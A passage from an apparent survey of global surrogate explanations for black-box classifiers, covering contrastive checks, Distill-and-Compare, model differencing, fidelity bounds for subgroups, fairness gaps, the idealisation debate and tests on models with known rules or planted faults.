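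*ReasonX*, the 2026 tool mentioned earlier, automates the comparison for trees of either kind. It turns each path into a set of linear conditions and searches them for a similar case with a different label. Users can add conditions, such as that a patient cannot become younger, and can leave parts of a case unspecified. In one demonstration, a tree labels a cup of water "liquid" if the room's temperature plus a heater's contribution is between 0 and 100 degrees. If the room is at −10 degrees and the heater's contribution is unspecified, *ReasonX* can return the full range that keeps the water liquid, 10 to 110 degrees, and the ranges above and below it that do not. A query about "patients over 80" with everything else unspecified would cover a whole group.

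These answers all describe the tree. According to *ReasonX*, they apply to the black box only if the tree has high fidelity, but high average fidelity over ordinary cases may not be enough.

### Whether the black box changes its label too

A simple check is to make the change that flips the surrogate's label and see whether the black box's label also flips. In *Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations*, Pedapati, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) built a measure around the reverse check, which starts from changes that affect the black box and tests whether a readable model responds the same way.

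The method generates two altered versions of each case $x$. The pertinent positive $p(x)$ gets the same label from the black box as $x$, while the pertinent negative $n(x)$ differs from $x$ in a few features and gets a different label. In the paper's example, a black box rejects a loan applicant aged 27 with a debt of 30,000 and a salary of 50,000. It still rejects the application with the debt reduced to 20,000, so this version is a pertinent positive. It approves the loan with a salary of 70,000, so that version is a pertinent negative.

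A readable model $T$ is locally consistent with the black box $B$ on this case if it meets three conditions:

$$T(x)=B(x),\qquad T(p(x))=B(x),\qquad T(n(x))\neq B(x).$$

The score is the share of cases that meet all three. To raise the score, Pedapati and colleagues convert each pair of altered cases into a clause, such as "salary between 40,000 and 65,000 and debt above 15,000". They round the limits to a fixed grid, which makes the clauses less specific to single cases. They then train a small tree with the clauses as features.

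They compared this tree with an ordinary surrogate tree trained on the black box's labels and with a tree trained on the recorded labels. The explanation method found pertinent negatives for four of their six datasets. For those four, the table gives the percentage of pertinent negatives to which each tree also assigned a label other than the black box's original one.

| Dataset | Ordinary surrogate | Tree trained on recorded labels | Tree built from contrasts |
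|---|---|---|---|
| Sky Survey | 38 | 44 | 59 |
| Credit Card | 23 | 50 | 75 |
| Waveform | 29 | 60 | 65 |
| WDBC (breast cancer) | 33 | 29 | 61 |

The ordinary surrogates missed most of the black box's label changes. On three of the four datasets they did worse than trees trained without any information from the black box.

Some of these failures occurred even where fidelity was high. On Sky Survey, the surrogate labelled 92.9% of test cases correctly and the black box 99.7%, so both must have been right, and therefore agreed, on at least 92.6%. Yet the surrogate reproduced only 38% of the label changes. By the same calculation, fidelity on the breast cancer data was at least 88%. A surrogate can match most of the black box's labels on ordinary cases and still be wrong about which changes would alter them, since the altered cases may lie where it had no training data.

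Building the tree from contrasts only partly solves the problem. When a case must meet all three conditions, the new trees' consistency on these four datasets ranges from 7% on Credit Card to 50% on the breast cancer data. The clauses can also be hard to read. Each of the four most important ones for Sky Survey sets limits on nine features.

Global contrasts do not have to go through a surrogate at all. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define a global contrastive reason as a set of features $S$ such that, for every case, some change to those features alone would alter the label. A softer version measures how often this happens when one draws new values for $S$ and leaves the rest of the case unchanged:

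$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\Pr_{z\sim D}\big(f(z)\neq f(x)\mid z_{\bar S}=x_{\bar S}\big)\big]\ge\delta.$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $D$ the distribution of cases, $\bar S$ the set of features left unchanged and $\delta$ the required probability.

The definition handles the classifier that the greedy tree failed on earlier, which flags patients who are over 70 or live alone, but not both. Moving any patient across the age of 70 changes the label, so age alone is a global contrastive reason, and drawing a new age at random changes the label half the time. If the classifier instead flagged only patients who are over 70 and live alone, age would no longer meet the strict definition, because changing it makes no difference for patients who live with others. The average probability that a random new age changes the label would fall to a quarter.

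Bassan and colleagues prove that, for any black box, one can find a global set with no superfluous features in polynomial time if a fixed dataset stands in for the distribution. The corresponding local problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a fast general method for it. However, the global result is only a list of features and does not give the direction of the change or the patients for whom it matters most. Methods that summarise counterfactuals for groups, such as AReS and GLOBE-CE, come closer to giving this information by looking for changes that flip the black box's label for many cases at once.

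Testing contrasts on the black box makes them more faithful to it, but the reader still needs recorded outcomes or medical knowledge to judge whether a confirmed contrast is a mistake by the black box.

### The black box against the recorded outcomes

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) explains a black box by training two readable models on the same cases, a mimic model on the black box's scores and an outcome model on what happened. The auditor needs the scores, the outcomes and at least some of the features the black box used, but doesn't have to run the black box on new cases.

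The mimic model minimises the average squared difference from the black box's scores, like the additive surrogates described earlier. For the outcome model, let $O(x^t)$ be the outcome of case $t$ out of $T$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The model predicts a probability $\hat P$ and minimises

$$-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[O(x^t)\log \hat P(x^t)+\big(1-O(x^t)\big)\log\big(1-\hat P(x^t)\big)\Big].$$

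This penalty is large when the model gave a low probability to the actual outcome. Both models are additive, with optional terms for pairs of features, so the auditor can subtract one from the other curve by curve. Tan and colleagues point out that there is no obvious way to subtract one decision tree from another.

Before subtracting, the auditor has to put the scores and the outcomes on the same scale. Some scores do not rise evenly with risk. For example, Chicago police used a score for the risk of being involved in a shooting, and the observed risk barely rises until the score reaches about 350, then climbs steeply. Where necessary, the method fits an increasing curve that makes the scores linear in the log-odds of the outcome. The mimic model then learns to predict the transformed scores.

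This calibration assumes that the scores were meant to track risk and that any overall distortion is an artefact. If the black box doubled everyone's odds of readmission, calibration would remove the excess and the comparison would not reveal it. The comparison can still reveal an error that varies with the features, such as one that affects older patients more than younger ones.

For feature $i$, the auditor subtracts the outcome model's curve $oh_i$ from the mimic's curve $sh_i$. Both curves vary with the training sample, so the difference needs a confidence interval:

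$$\overline{sh_i-oh_i}\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\widehat{\text{Var}}(sh_i)+\widehat{\text{Var}}(oh_i)-2\,\widehat{\text{Cov}}(sh_i,oh_i)}.$$

The bar marks an average over repeated fits. To estimate the variances, Tan and colleagues set aside test cases in $K$ ways and, for each, split the remaining cases into training and validation sets in $L$ ways. They average the curve over the $L$ fits for each test set and measure how much these averages vary across the $K$ test sets.

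Suppose that at age 85 the hospital's mimic curve is at 0.30 and the outcome curve is at 0.75, both in log-odds. The difference is −0.45, and $e^{-0.45}$ is about 0.64, so the odds of readmission implied by the black box's scores are about 36% lower than those implied by the outcomes, other features being equal. If the variances of the two curves at that age are 0.03 and 0.04 and their covariance is 0.02, the margin is $1.96\sqrt{0.03}$, or 0.34, and the interval runs from −0.79 to −0.11. The interval excludes zero, so sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. Without the covariance, the margin would be 0.52 and the interval would include zero. The margin is smaller with the covariance because models trained on the same samples share some of their noise, which cancels when one curve is subtracted from the other.

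Each interval applies to a single point on the curve. An auditor who checks 50 ages with exact 95% intervals should expect two or three to exclude zero by chance even if the models agree everywhere. The estimated variances tend to be too large, which reduces false alarms, but an isolated gap is still weak evidence.

A gap that survives this check may still not be an error of the black box. If $s$ and $o$ are the curves that best describe the black box and the outcomes, and $\hat s$ and $\hat o$ are the fitted ones, then

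$$\hat s-\hat o=(s-o)+(\hat s-s)-(\hat o-o).$$

Only the first bracket measures how far the black box departs from the outcomes. The other two are errors in the readable models. The confidence interval accounts for random variation in these errors, but not for a bias that every fit shares. Close agreement on other features gives some reassurance that the mimic is faithful.

Tan and colleagues list several reasons a gap may appear. The group may be rare in the black box's training data or in the auditor's. The black box may be unable to represent an interaction that the outcome model has learned, or its designers may have deliberately kept it simple for extreme values. It may also use features that the auditor does not have. The comparison alone cannot show which of these reasons apply.

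Tan and colleagues offer a separate test for missing features. Suppose the black box uses the number of missed appointments, which also predicts readmission, but the auditor's data lack it. The mimic will then make large errors on some patients, and the outcome model will tend to make large errors on the same ones. A positive correlation between the two sets of errors therefore suggests that a feature is missing. But if the black box used a feature that doesn't predict the outcome, leaving it out would increase the mimic's errors and not the outcome model's, so the test could miss the kind of feature an auditor would most want to know about.

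Features that the black box's makers excluded on purpose, such as race, are different from missing features. Tan and colleagues add these excluded features to the mimic whenever the auditor has them. As in Rudin's re-arrest example, a non-flat curve for race does not prove that the black box uses race. Comparing that curve with the outcome curve indicates whether recorded outcomes differ by race as much as the scores do.

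Comparing the mimic with the outcome model comes closer than the other contrasts in use to revealing prediction errors by itself, and the auditor doesn't have to guess in advance which feature is at fault. For a confounded pattern, however, the recorded outcomes are the wrong foil. If past treatment lowered the death rate of pneumonia patients with asthma, both models' curves fall for asthma, and subtracting one from the other hides the pattern. A doctor is more likely to notice it in either curve alone. Miller observes that people tend to ask for explanations when they expected something else, and here the foil is the doctor's expectation that asthma raises the risk, which is not in the records.

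### One model against another

When the hospital retrains its classifier, it may want to know which patients the new version treats differently. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this called DeltaXplainer. It pools the training cases of both versions and labels each case 1 if the versions disagree and 0 if they agree. It then fits a tree to these labels, rather than to either version's predictions, and turns every path that ends in "disagree" into a rule. The user sets the minimum number of cases per leaf, which keeps the rules few and broad.

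In a demonstration on synthetic loan applications, Rida and colleagues retrained a classifier after artificially shifting the applicants' ages, salaries and education levels. DeltaXplainer returned four rules, each covering between 1% and 2% of the cases, that identified the region the shift created. All four concerned salaries above about 170,000, and one applied only to people older than 109.

Smaller changes were harder to describe. The next table shows results on ELEC2, a real-world dataset, with each leaf holding at least 1% of the cases. Precision is the share of rule-covered cases on which the classifiers disagreed, and recall is the share of all disagreements that the rules covered.

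| Change to the later data | Rules | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight random noise | 2.0 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Permuted feature values | 30.3 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Abrupt shift | 7.5 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

After the slight noise, the tree predicted with 95% accuracy whether the classifiers would agree, mainly because they usually did, but its rules missed three quarters of the disagreements. Allowing leaves with a single case raised recall only to 0.39 and produced about 60 rules. Requiring 10% of the cases in each leaf left no rules. This tree can miss small groups as easily as ordinary surrogate trees do.

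Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023) object in *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* that a tree of disagreements does not show where in each model's decision logic the difference arises. A separate surrogate tree for each model shows that logic, but the two trees may split on different features from the root down, which makes them hard to compare. Their joint surrogate tree starts with splits that both models share and divides into a subtree for each model only where the models need different splits.

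At each node, the algorithm compares the impurity left by the best shared split with the impurity left if each model has its own best split. In the general version, the trees separate when

$$\text{imp}_1+\text{imp}_2\le\alpha\,\text{imp}_{\text{shared}}.$$

At $\alpha=1$ the trees always separate immediately, because choosing a split for each tree can never do worse than sharing one. Lower values of $\alpha$ keep them together for longer. Haldar and colleagues used a stricter rule in their experiments, separating the trees only when a model's labels at that node are all the same or a single split can sort them perfectly.

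One example compares a logistic regression with a random forest on breast cancer data. When one measurement is at least 116.05, the forest's surrogate gives every case label 0, but the regression's surrogate gives label 1 if that measurement is also below 118.85 and another is below 0.1. A reader can see the narrow region where the surrogates disagree and the shared test that leads to it. The surrogates may disagree where the original models do not, so an optional step further splits the impure leaves in regions where the surrogates disagree.

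The library ContrXT makes a similar comparison for text classifiers, using binary decision diagrams, which represent a classifier's decision criteria as a network of yes-or-no tests. It takes the predictions of two classifiers, encodes how their decision logic differs and describes the changes in sentences. Its main use is to compare versions of one classifier over time. According to Miller's summary, philosophers call this a T-contrast, meaning a contrast between a property something has at one time and a different property it has later.

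None of these comparisons requires recorded outcomes, which is useful when a model is too new to have any. Without outcomes, the comparisons can still show that errors exist, but not which model made them. Suppose a rule covers 60 patients, and the old and new readmission classifiers disagree about all of them. Each patient either returns or does not, so exactly one classifier is wrong about each patient. Together the classifiers make 60 errors, so at least one of them makes 30 or more. If the new classifier calls all 60 patients low-risk and 45 return, it made 45 of the errors and the old one made 15.

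Errors that both versions make never appear in such a rule. To find those errors, the hospital could replace the second classifier with the recorded outcomes and refit DeltaXplainer's tree. The tree would then describe where the black box is wrong, without using a surrogate of the black box.

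## What agreement with the black box guarantees about subgroups

A fidelity of 95% is an average over all cases, so a surrogate can reach it and still misrepresent the black box's predictions for every member of a small subgroup. This matters because systematic errors are concentrated in subgroups.

### The bound

Let $d$ be the share of all cases on which the surrogate and the black box disagree, so that fidelity is $1-d$, and let $p$ be the share of cases that belong to a subgroup $S$. Burger writes overall disagreement as a weighted average of the disagreement in each region of the data. With two regions, the subgroup and everyone else, this becomes

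$$d = p\,d_S + (1-p)\,d_{\text{rest}}.$$

The last term cannot be negative, so $p\,d_S$ is at most $d$, and therefore

$$d_S \le \frac{d}{p}.$$

The same limit applies to error rates because, as with accuracy over all cases, only disagreements can make them differ. If $e_S$ is the share of the subgroup that a model mislabels, $g$ the surrogate and $b$ the black box, then

$$|e_S(g)-e_S(b)| \le d_S \le \frac{d}{p}.$$

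The difference in error rates reaches $d/p$ only if every disagreement falls inside the subgroup and the same model is wrong each time. If each model is wrong on some of the disagreements, the difference is smaller, and the two models can even have equal error rates in the subgroup while mislabelling different people.

Suppose the hospital tests its surrogate on 10,000 patients and finds 95% fidelity, which means the surrogate and the classifier disagree on 500. In a subgroup of 2,000 of these patients, they can disagree on at most 500, or 25%. If the surrogate mislabels 40% of that subgroup, the classifier must mislabel between 15% and 65% of it. In a subgroup of 300, the two models could disagree about every patient. The classifier could then be wrong about all 300 even if the surrogate is right about all of them, so the fidelity figure puts no limit on the classifier's error rate in that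 subgroup.

The table gives the largest possible difference between the two error rates, in percentage points, for subgroups of these 10,000 patients.

| Patients in subgroup | 95% fidelity | 99% fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | no limit | 33 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 25 | 5 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 2 |

The bound is informative only for subgroups larger than the total number of disagreements. It guarantees a difference of at most five percentage points for a subgroup of 300 only if the models disagree on no more than 15 of the 10,000 patients. That requires a fidelity of at least 99.85%, far higher than any of Craven and Shavlik's trees achieved.

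These are worst cases. If the 500 disagreements were spread evenly, only 15 would fall in the subgroup of 300. But a greedy tree tends to split off small groups late or not at all, so its disagreements may well be concentrated in small groups that the classifier treats unusually. *Context-Adaptive Inference* warns that a global surrogate can smooth away distinct regimes in a model's behaviour, and an analyst looking for faults would want to see those regimes.

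The bound also applies only to the population used to measure $d$, so measuring fidelity on synthetic patients gives no bound for real ones. When Burger generated synthetic people by adding Gaussian noise to census records, about 73% of them broke a physical constraint, such as the rule that capital gains cannot be negative. Preserving the correlations between features did not lower this figure.

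### Hidden faults and false alarms

Suppose 300 of the hospital's patients are on dialysis, and 240 of them return within a month. The classifier labels all 300 low-risk, so it is wrong about 80% of them. The surrogate, which has no split on dialysis, puts them in a leaf for people who take more than five medicines and labels them high-risk, so it is wrong about only 20%. A doctor who reads the tree would find this rule sensible and see that its labels mostly match the outcomes, so neither check would reveal the classifier's fault. Disagreeing with the classifier on these patients lowers the surrogate's overall fidelity by only three percentage points.

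The opposite failure is a false alarm. This time the classifier correctly treats dialysis patients as likely to return and labels all 300 high-risk. The surrogate places them in a low-risk leaf because most had no more than one earlier admission. The doctor objects that this leaf includes dialysis patients. The hospital checks its records, finds that 240 of the 300 returned, and starts to repair a fault that its classifier does not have.

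Eshbaugh's house-price network, trained only on the middle range of incomes, shows milder versions of both failures. In the lowest tenth of incomes, the fidelity of its linear surrogate fell to 0.29, and the surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was 0.676, compared with the network's 0.548, so the surrogate made the network look worse than it was. In the highest tenth, the surrogate predicted better than the network. The surrogate's error was only 17% higher than in the middle range, while the network's was 79% higher, so anyone judging the network by its surrogate would have missed most of the decline.

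Research on distillation suggests that a bias found in a copy may have arisen during copying, although the copies in these studies are neural networks, not readable surrogates. Kenfack, Aïvodji and Ebrahimi Kahou (2024), in *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation*, found that a copy can perform much worse on the worst-off subgroups even when the models it learned from had been debiased. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) also reports that copies became more biased than their originals.

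The analyst can settle either case by running the original model on the subgroup. The classifier's labels for the 300 dialysis patients show whether it treats them as the tree does, and the recorded outcomes show which labels were wrong. A random sample of 100 of these patients would usually be enough to estimate the share labelled high-risk to within ten percentage points. If the owner of a secret model will not run it, the analyst can make the same comparison for anyone whose score the owner has released.

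False alarms are easier to catch this way than hidden faults because the analyst can check the patients covered by the suspicious rule. When a fault is hidden, the analyst has no reason to check dialysis patients rather than any other group. Checking fidelity leaf by leaf helps only if the affected patients make up much of a leaf. If the surrogate disagrees with the classifier on all 300 dialysis patients in a leaf of 3,000 but matches it on the rest, the leaf's fidelity is still 90%.

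The analyst could more usefully collect all 500 disagreements and look for what they have in common, for example by fitting a second tree to them, as DeltaXplainer does for two versions of a classifier. Since 300 of the 500 are dialysis patients, the pattern should be easy to find if the data include dialysis status.

### Fidelity gaps between demographic groups

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how evenly surrogates copy black boxes across demographic groups. For each of four datasets, they trained two black boxes, a neural network and a logistic regression, on half of the records. They fitted the surrogates on another 30%, tuned them on 10%, and tested them on the last 10%. The global surrogates were an additive model and a small decision tree. The models did not receive group membership as a separate input.

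The table shows how far fidelity for the worst-copied group fell below overall fidelity, in percentage points, when the black box was a neural network.

| Prediction task | Records | Groups | Additive model | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | two, by sex | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | 20,427 | five, by race | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | 21,139 | two, by sex | 1.2 | 1.1 |
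| Re-offending | 6,150 | two, by race | 0.2 | 0.9 |

With a gap of 13.5 points, an overall fidelity of 95%, for example, would fall to 81.5% for the group the surrogate copies worst. On the bar-exam data, the average gap between pairs of racial groups was about seven points for both surrogates. In the other three datasets, fidelity differed between the two groups by at most 4.5 points for either kind of black box.

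The small gaps do not show that the surrogate is faithful in every subgroup. If a group makes up half of the cases and overall fidelity is 95%, the bound already limits disagreement in that group to 10%. The gap between men and women could therefore be small even if the surrogate and the black box disagreed about every one of a few hundred dialysis patients. Balagopalan and colleagues also chose their groups in advance, but someone searching for unknown faults does not know which groups to compare.

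The size of a fidelity gap between subgroups can depend on the measure. When a tree copied the black box, a logistic regression, on the intensive-care data, its fidelity for men and women differed by only 1.2 points. The difference was 8.1 points on a measure of how well the tree ranks patients flagged by the black box above other patients. The black box predicted death at nearly the same rate for both sexes, so a surrogate can copy a model less closely for one group than for another even when the model's prediction rates for the two groups are similar.

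Someone who uses a surrogate to check for discrimination may care less about individual labels than about the gap between how often the black box flags each of two groups. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the surrogate's error in this gap equals the difference between its average signed errors, relative to the black box, in the two groups. Suppose the black box flags 40% of men and 30% of women, while its surrogate flags 42% and 27%. The surrogate's average errors are +2 and −3 points, so it overstates the gap by five points. Opposite errors within a group cancel, so a surrogate could get the gap exactly right and still disagree with the black box about many individuals.

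Balagopalan and colleagues tried to reduce the gaps by repeating records from smaller groups until every group was equally represented in the tree's training data. The gaps did not shrink consistently, and on the intensive-care data with a logistic regression, they grew substantially. Lack of data is probably not the whole cause, since the group for which the tree matched the black box least well was not always the smallest.

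Changing the black box had more effect. When Balagopalan and colleagues trained the bar-exam network to predict success at more similar rates across races, the tree's average fidelity gap between groups fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but its ranking gap rose from 5.8 to 7.0. This approach helps little when an analyst has to examine a model already in use.

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, used simulated data to look for causes of these disparities. In one simulation, they removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data if one feature was below a threshold, then tested on the whole group. In others, they made the feature's effect on the outcome differ between groups, or withheld a feature that affected the outcome. All three changes widened the gap between groups in how well LIME's local surrogates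 matched the black box, especially when the black box was a neural network. The last two changes had similar effects on real income data.

These conditions can also make the black box less accurate for a group. Surrogates may therefore be least reliable for some of the groups where a fault is most likely. Mhasawade and colleagues tested only a local method, so it is still unclear whether the same causes affect global trees as strongly.

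Studies of other kinds of explanation have found disparities too. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) tested six methods on three datasets and found that some, including the feature-importance method SHAP, were more prone to disparities than others. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) found differences by gender in the quality of feature-importance scores for language models. A review, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), concludes that such differences may come from bias in the model or from the assumptions of the explanation method. An analyst therefore can't tell from a disparity alone whether the black box is biased.

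### What a surrogate adds to the outputs

Anyone who has the black box's outputs already has everything needed to build the surrogate. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, make this point precise. They consider an ideal decision-maker who knows how features, predictions, explanations and true outcomes are jointly distributed, and who always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. If $R$ is that payoff, $X$ the features, $\hat Y$ the prediction and $Z$ an explanation computed from the two, then

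$$R_{X\cup\hat Y\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat Y}.$$

The explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has the information it was computed from. The proof relies on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing information cannot make it more useful to such a reasoner. Guo and colleagues explicitly count a surrogate model's parameters as an explanation. Labels for invented patients do contain new information about the black box, but the analyst gets it by querying the black box, before growing a tree.

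Real analysts fall far short of this ideal because there are too many possible subgroups to read through. Twenty yes-or-no features allow about 3.5 billion, and as features are added, the number grows as fast as the number of rules that made early rule extraction impractical. A tree with 16 leaves narrows the search to 16 groups, and any advantage a surrogate has must come from directing the reader's attention in this way.

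A surrogate tree may, however, direct attention to the wrong groups, because it chooses splits that separate the black box's labels without using the outcomes. Suppose the classifier gives dialysis patients the same low-risk label as most patients who take few medicines. Separating them would not help the tree match the classifier, even if the label is right for the others and wrong for those on dialysis. The surrogate then has perfect fidelity for dialysis patients and repeats every error, but the tree never mentions dialysis. Querying the classifier would reveal no disagreement either. Only sorting the errors by dialysis status, or by something related to it, would expose the fault.

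Whether a surrogate reveals errors also depends on what the reader knows about the task. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, distinguish understanding what a model will predict from understanding when it is wrong. They analyze how people judge a new case whose true label they cannot see. Unless these people have relevant knowledge of the task, an explanation derived from the model can help them understand what it will predict, but not when it is wrong. A reader who doesn't know that asthma is dangerous for pneumonia patients can learn from a surrogate that the model predicts lower risk for those with asthma, but has no reason to suspect an error.

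Relevant knowledge can also mislead people. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, participants were more likely to accept a prediction when its explanation matched their intuitions. This is a risk when a surrogate hides a fault by replacing the classifier's odd treatment of a subgroup with a rule that seems reasonable. The 2026 review describes a related study in which students saw simplified decision-tree explanations as fairer than complex ones, even when the underlying decisions were equally biased.

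### Whether an imperfect copy can explain

Rudin argues that imperfect fidelity undermines surrogates altogether. An explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Someone who cannot tell which explanations are wrong cannot trust any particular one, and Rudin concludes that they therefore cannot trust the black box either.

This argument is strongest against relying on a surrogate alone, as a patient or a judge might have to. An analyst who can run the original model can identify exactly which recorded cases belong to the 10%. But for future patients unlike those in the records, the analyst is in much the same position as the patient or the judge.

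Even if a surrogate agreed perfectly with the black box, the two could make the same predictions for different reasons. Rudin raises this objection to a well-known analysis of the re-arrest score COMPAS, and suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That name would at least discourage readers from assuming that the black box uses the surrogate's rules.

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) reconstructs this kind of criticism as an argument with three premises: explanation models compute something different from the original model, they copy it imperfectly, and a model with both defects probably gives no significant understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third because science has many counterexamples.

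The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature but ignores the attraction between molecules, and its predictions are far off in some conditions. Yet students who learn it come to understand something real about gases. Fleisher argues that such distortions help by making a model simple enough to grasp, marking some factors as unimportant by setting their effect to zero, and isolating one pattern from many others. His main example from machine learning is LIME, which does all three near a single case. He concedes that explanation methods often disagree and that well-supported uses may be rare now.

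In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) also replies to Rudin that science has not historically demanded strict fidelity to the truth. On this view, the task is to separate legitimate idealisations from deceptive explanations.

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez defends global surrogates but doubts that they are idealisations in either of the usual senses. Scientists introduce some idealisations because the full calculation is too hard, and hope to remove them later. A surrogate refined in this way would eventually become the black box it was meant to explain. Other idealisations keep only the true causes that make a difference to the result. But several surrogates with different features and weights may copy a model equally well, so Páez sees no basis for treating one of them as the true account. An interested party can also select one that misleads.

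According to Páez, a reader understands the black box if the surrogate helps them to predict correctly how its output would change when the inputs change, and to use that knowledge. One of Páez's examples is the decision tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a diabetes classifier. Developers could use it to diagnose problems in the classifier, and patients could see which changes in behaviour might lower their predicted risk. Páez requires that the surrogate approximate the original reasonably well and that its makers test it on users.

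These replies make a good case that an imperfect copy can give some understanding of a model, but they are less useful to someone looking for faults. The gas law leaves out the attraction between molecules. That is harmless to an engineer roughly estimating pressure in ordinary conditions, but it would mislead a chemist studying the attraction. A short surrogate leaves out exceptions to the black box's main patterns, and odd treatment of a small subgroup is likely to be one of them. Physicists also know roughly where the gas law stops working, while a surrogate's developers have to find its limits by measuring fidelity subgroup by subgroup.

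## Tests on models whose rules or faults are known

An experimenter can learn what a surrogate misses by fitting it to a model with public rules or a deliberately planted fault, then checking whether the surrogate shows those rules or that fault.

### Recovering known rules

A published formula, the stop-and-frisk score, estimates how likely a person stopped by New York police is to have a weapon. It gives three points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, one if a secondary reason was the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in the person's clothing. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan and colleagues used the formula to score 126,457 stops, then fitted their additive mimic model to predict the scores from 40 features. The mimic gave the formula's three features weights of 3, 1 and 1, and every other feature a weight of zero.

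This was an easy test because the formula is a sum of single-feature terms, which an additive model can copy exactly. A plain linear surrogate also had an error of 0.00. The success is therefore weak evidence about surrogates of more complicated models.

The Chicago police score for involvement in a shooting was harder to test because its formula was not available. The released data contain 16 features, and the police say that their score uses only eight of them. Tan and colleagues gave the mimic all 16, and it assigned importance only to the eight that the police named. The outcome model, trained on the same people, also assigned importance to the unused features, which include race and sex. Those features therefore carried information about shootings, and a mimic that had partly learned to describe the outcomes instead of the score would probably have used them.

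This is good evidence that a surrogate can identify a model's inputs when the auditor has data on all of them. If one of the eight had been missing, the mimic might have put weight on an unused feature that correlates with it. The test doesn't show that the curves have the right shape. A random forest copied the scores more closely, with a typical error of 14.0 points against the curves' 17.2 on a 500-point scale, so the curves probably left out some of the score's structure.

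A test on pneumonia records did concern the shape of the curves. Tan and colleagues trained a neural network on blood oxygen and breathing rate after medical experts had divided both into bins, such as "normal" or "high". They then trained the surrogate to predict the network's outputs from the original continuous values, without the bins. The surrogate's curves still reproduced the expected intervals, revealing a data preparation decision that could not be read off the patients' measurements. Tan and colleagues judged the match from plots, without a numerical score.

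Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, scored surrogates on rules that are harder to recover. They simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and planted a relationship in the outcomes, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. They trained neural networks with up to 38,401 weights on these patients. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, used a calculation tool to study each network and wrote a surrogate out of linear terms, bends and products of two features. In all 39 runs with the tool, the surrogate contained the planted relationship, at 85% to 111% of its strength in the network. In 21 runs on networks with nothing planted, there were no false alarms. Astra did as well when it could only query a network's predictions as when it could also use the weights. The products let the surrogates include interactions, which single-feature curves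 cannot express.

### Where a network misses its target

To test whether surrogates can reveal a model's errors as well as recover its rules, Tan and colleagues invented a function of ten features, two of which have no effect. They trained neural networks on 50,000 examples of it. The function is a sum of curves, which is hard for neural networks to learn because each layer mixes all the features and so introduces combinations that the function doesn't contain. An additive model trained directly on the examples had a typical error of 0.02. One network's error was 0.14, and a much smaller network's was nearly 0.5.

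The surrogate of the larger network mostly followed the true curves but missed some of their more complicated parts. The additive model trained directly on the examples did not miss these parts, so Tan and colleagues attribute the misses to the network rather than to the additive form. They also checked this against the networks' errors. At feature values where the surrogate's curves departed from the truth, the larger network's error rose from 0.14 to 0.17. At values where the smaller network's surrogate matched the truth, that network's error fell from 0.48 to 0.42. The curves did show where the networks were less accurate, though the differences are modest.

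Some of the network's error never reaches the curves. The surrogate of the larger network had an error of 0.12 against the true function and a typical distance of 0.08 from the network. The true function is additive and the surrogate is the best additive fit to the network, so these two departures should be roughly unrelated, and their squares should add up to the square of the network's error:

$$0.12^2 + 0.08^2 = 0.0208 \approx 0.14^2.$$

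By this estimate, about 70% of the network's squared error is visible in the surrogate. The other 30% consists mainly of spurious interactions that the network learned, which the curves do not show.

The same experiment also included partial dependence, which needs no surrogate. This method sets one feature to a chosen value for every case, averages the network's outputs, and repeats this for other values to draw a curve. Its curves were similar in shape to the surrogates' and had the same errors on both networks, 0.12 and 0.46. On this function, the surrogate revealed the network's misfit no better than simple queries to the network did.

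### Altered labels

In the Bikeshare data, Tan and colleagues planted a fault by doubling the number of rentals whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18 degrees. They retrained the network and fitted a new surrogate. The surrogate's temperature curve gained a bump, but so did its curve for "feeling temperature", a feature whose correlation with temperature is 0.988. In a second test, they raised rentals by a fixed amount at humidities between 55 and 65. Humidity is not strongly correlated with any other feature (the highest correlation is 0.346, with wind speed), and the surrogate recovered the change.

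The surrogate therefore detected both faults but linked the first to two features. The experiment doesn't show whether the network had learned to rely on feeling temperature or the surrogate had divided one effect between two curves. An analyst could investigate by changing one feature in queries to the network while holding the other fixed. However, some of those queries would describe weather that rarely occurs, and the network's outputs for them may be uninformative.

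Wrong labels are a useful fault to plant because, like confounded patterns, they can go unnoticed in tests on held-out records. In a more realistic case, Liu and Yang lowered the recorded risk of death for simulated women farmers over 65, about 4% of the patients, to imitate deaths that go unrecorded when families take patients home to die. The network trained on these labels predicted odds of death for this group about 80% lower than a network trained on the true labels. Astra, with its calculation tool, identified the subgroup in all six runs.

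Liu and Yang also wrote a script for this task that fits an additive surrogate to the network's outputs, then searches for subgroups in which the surrogate and the network disagree. The surrogate is useful here because it is too simple to represent the mistreatment of a subgroup, so the mistreatment shows up as disagreement. The script did as well as the other language models they tried.

### Flaws planted in stroke models

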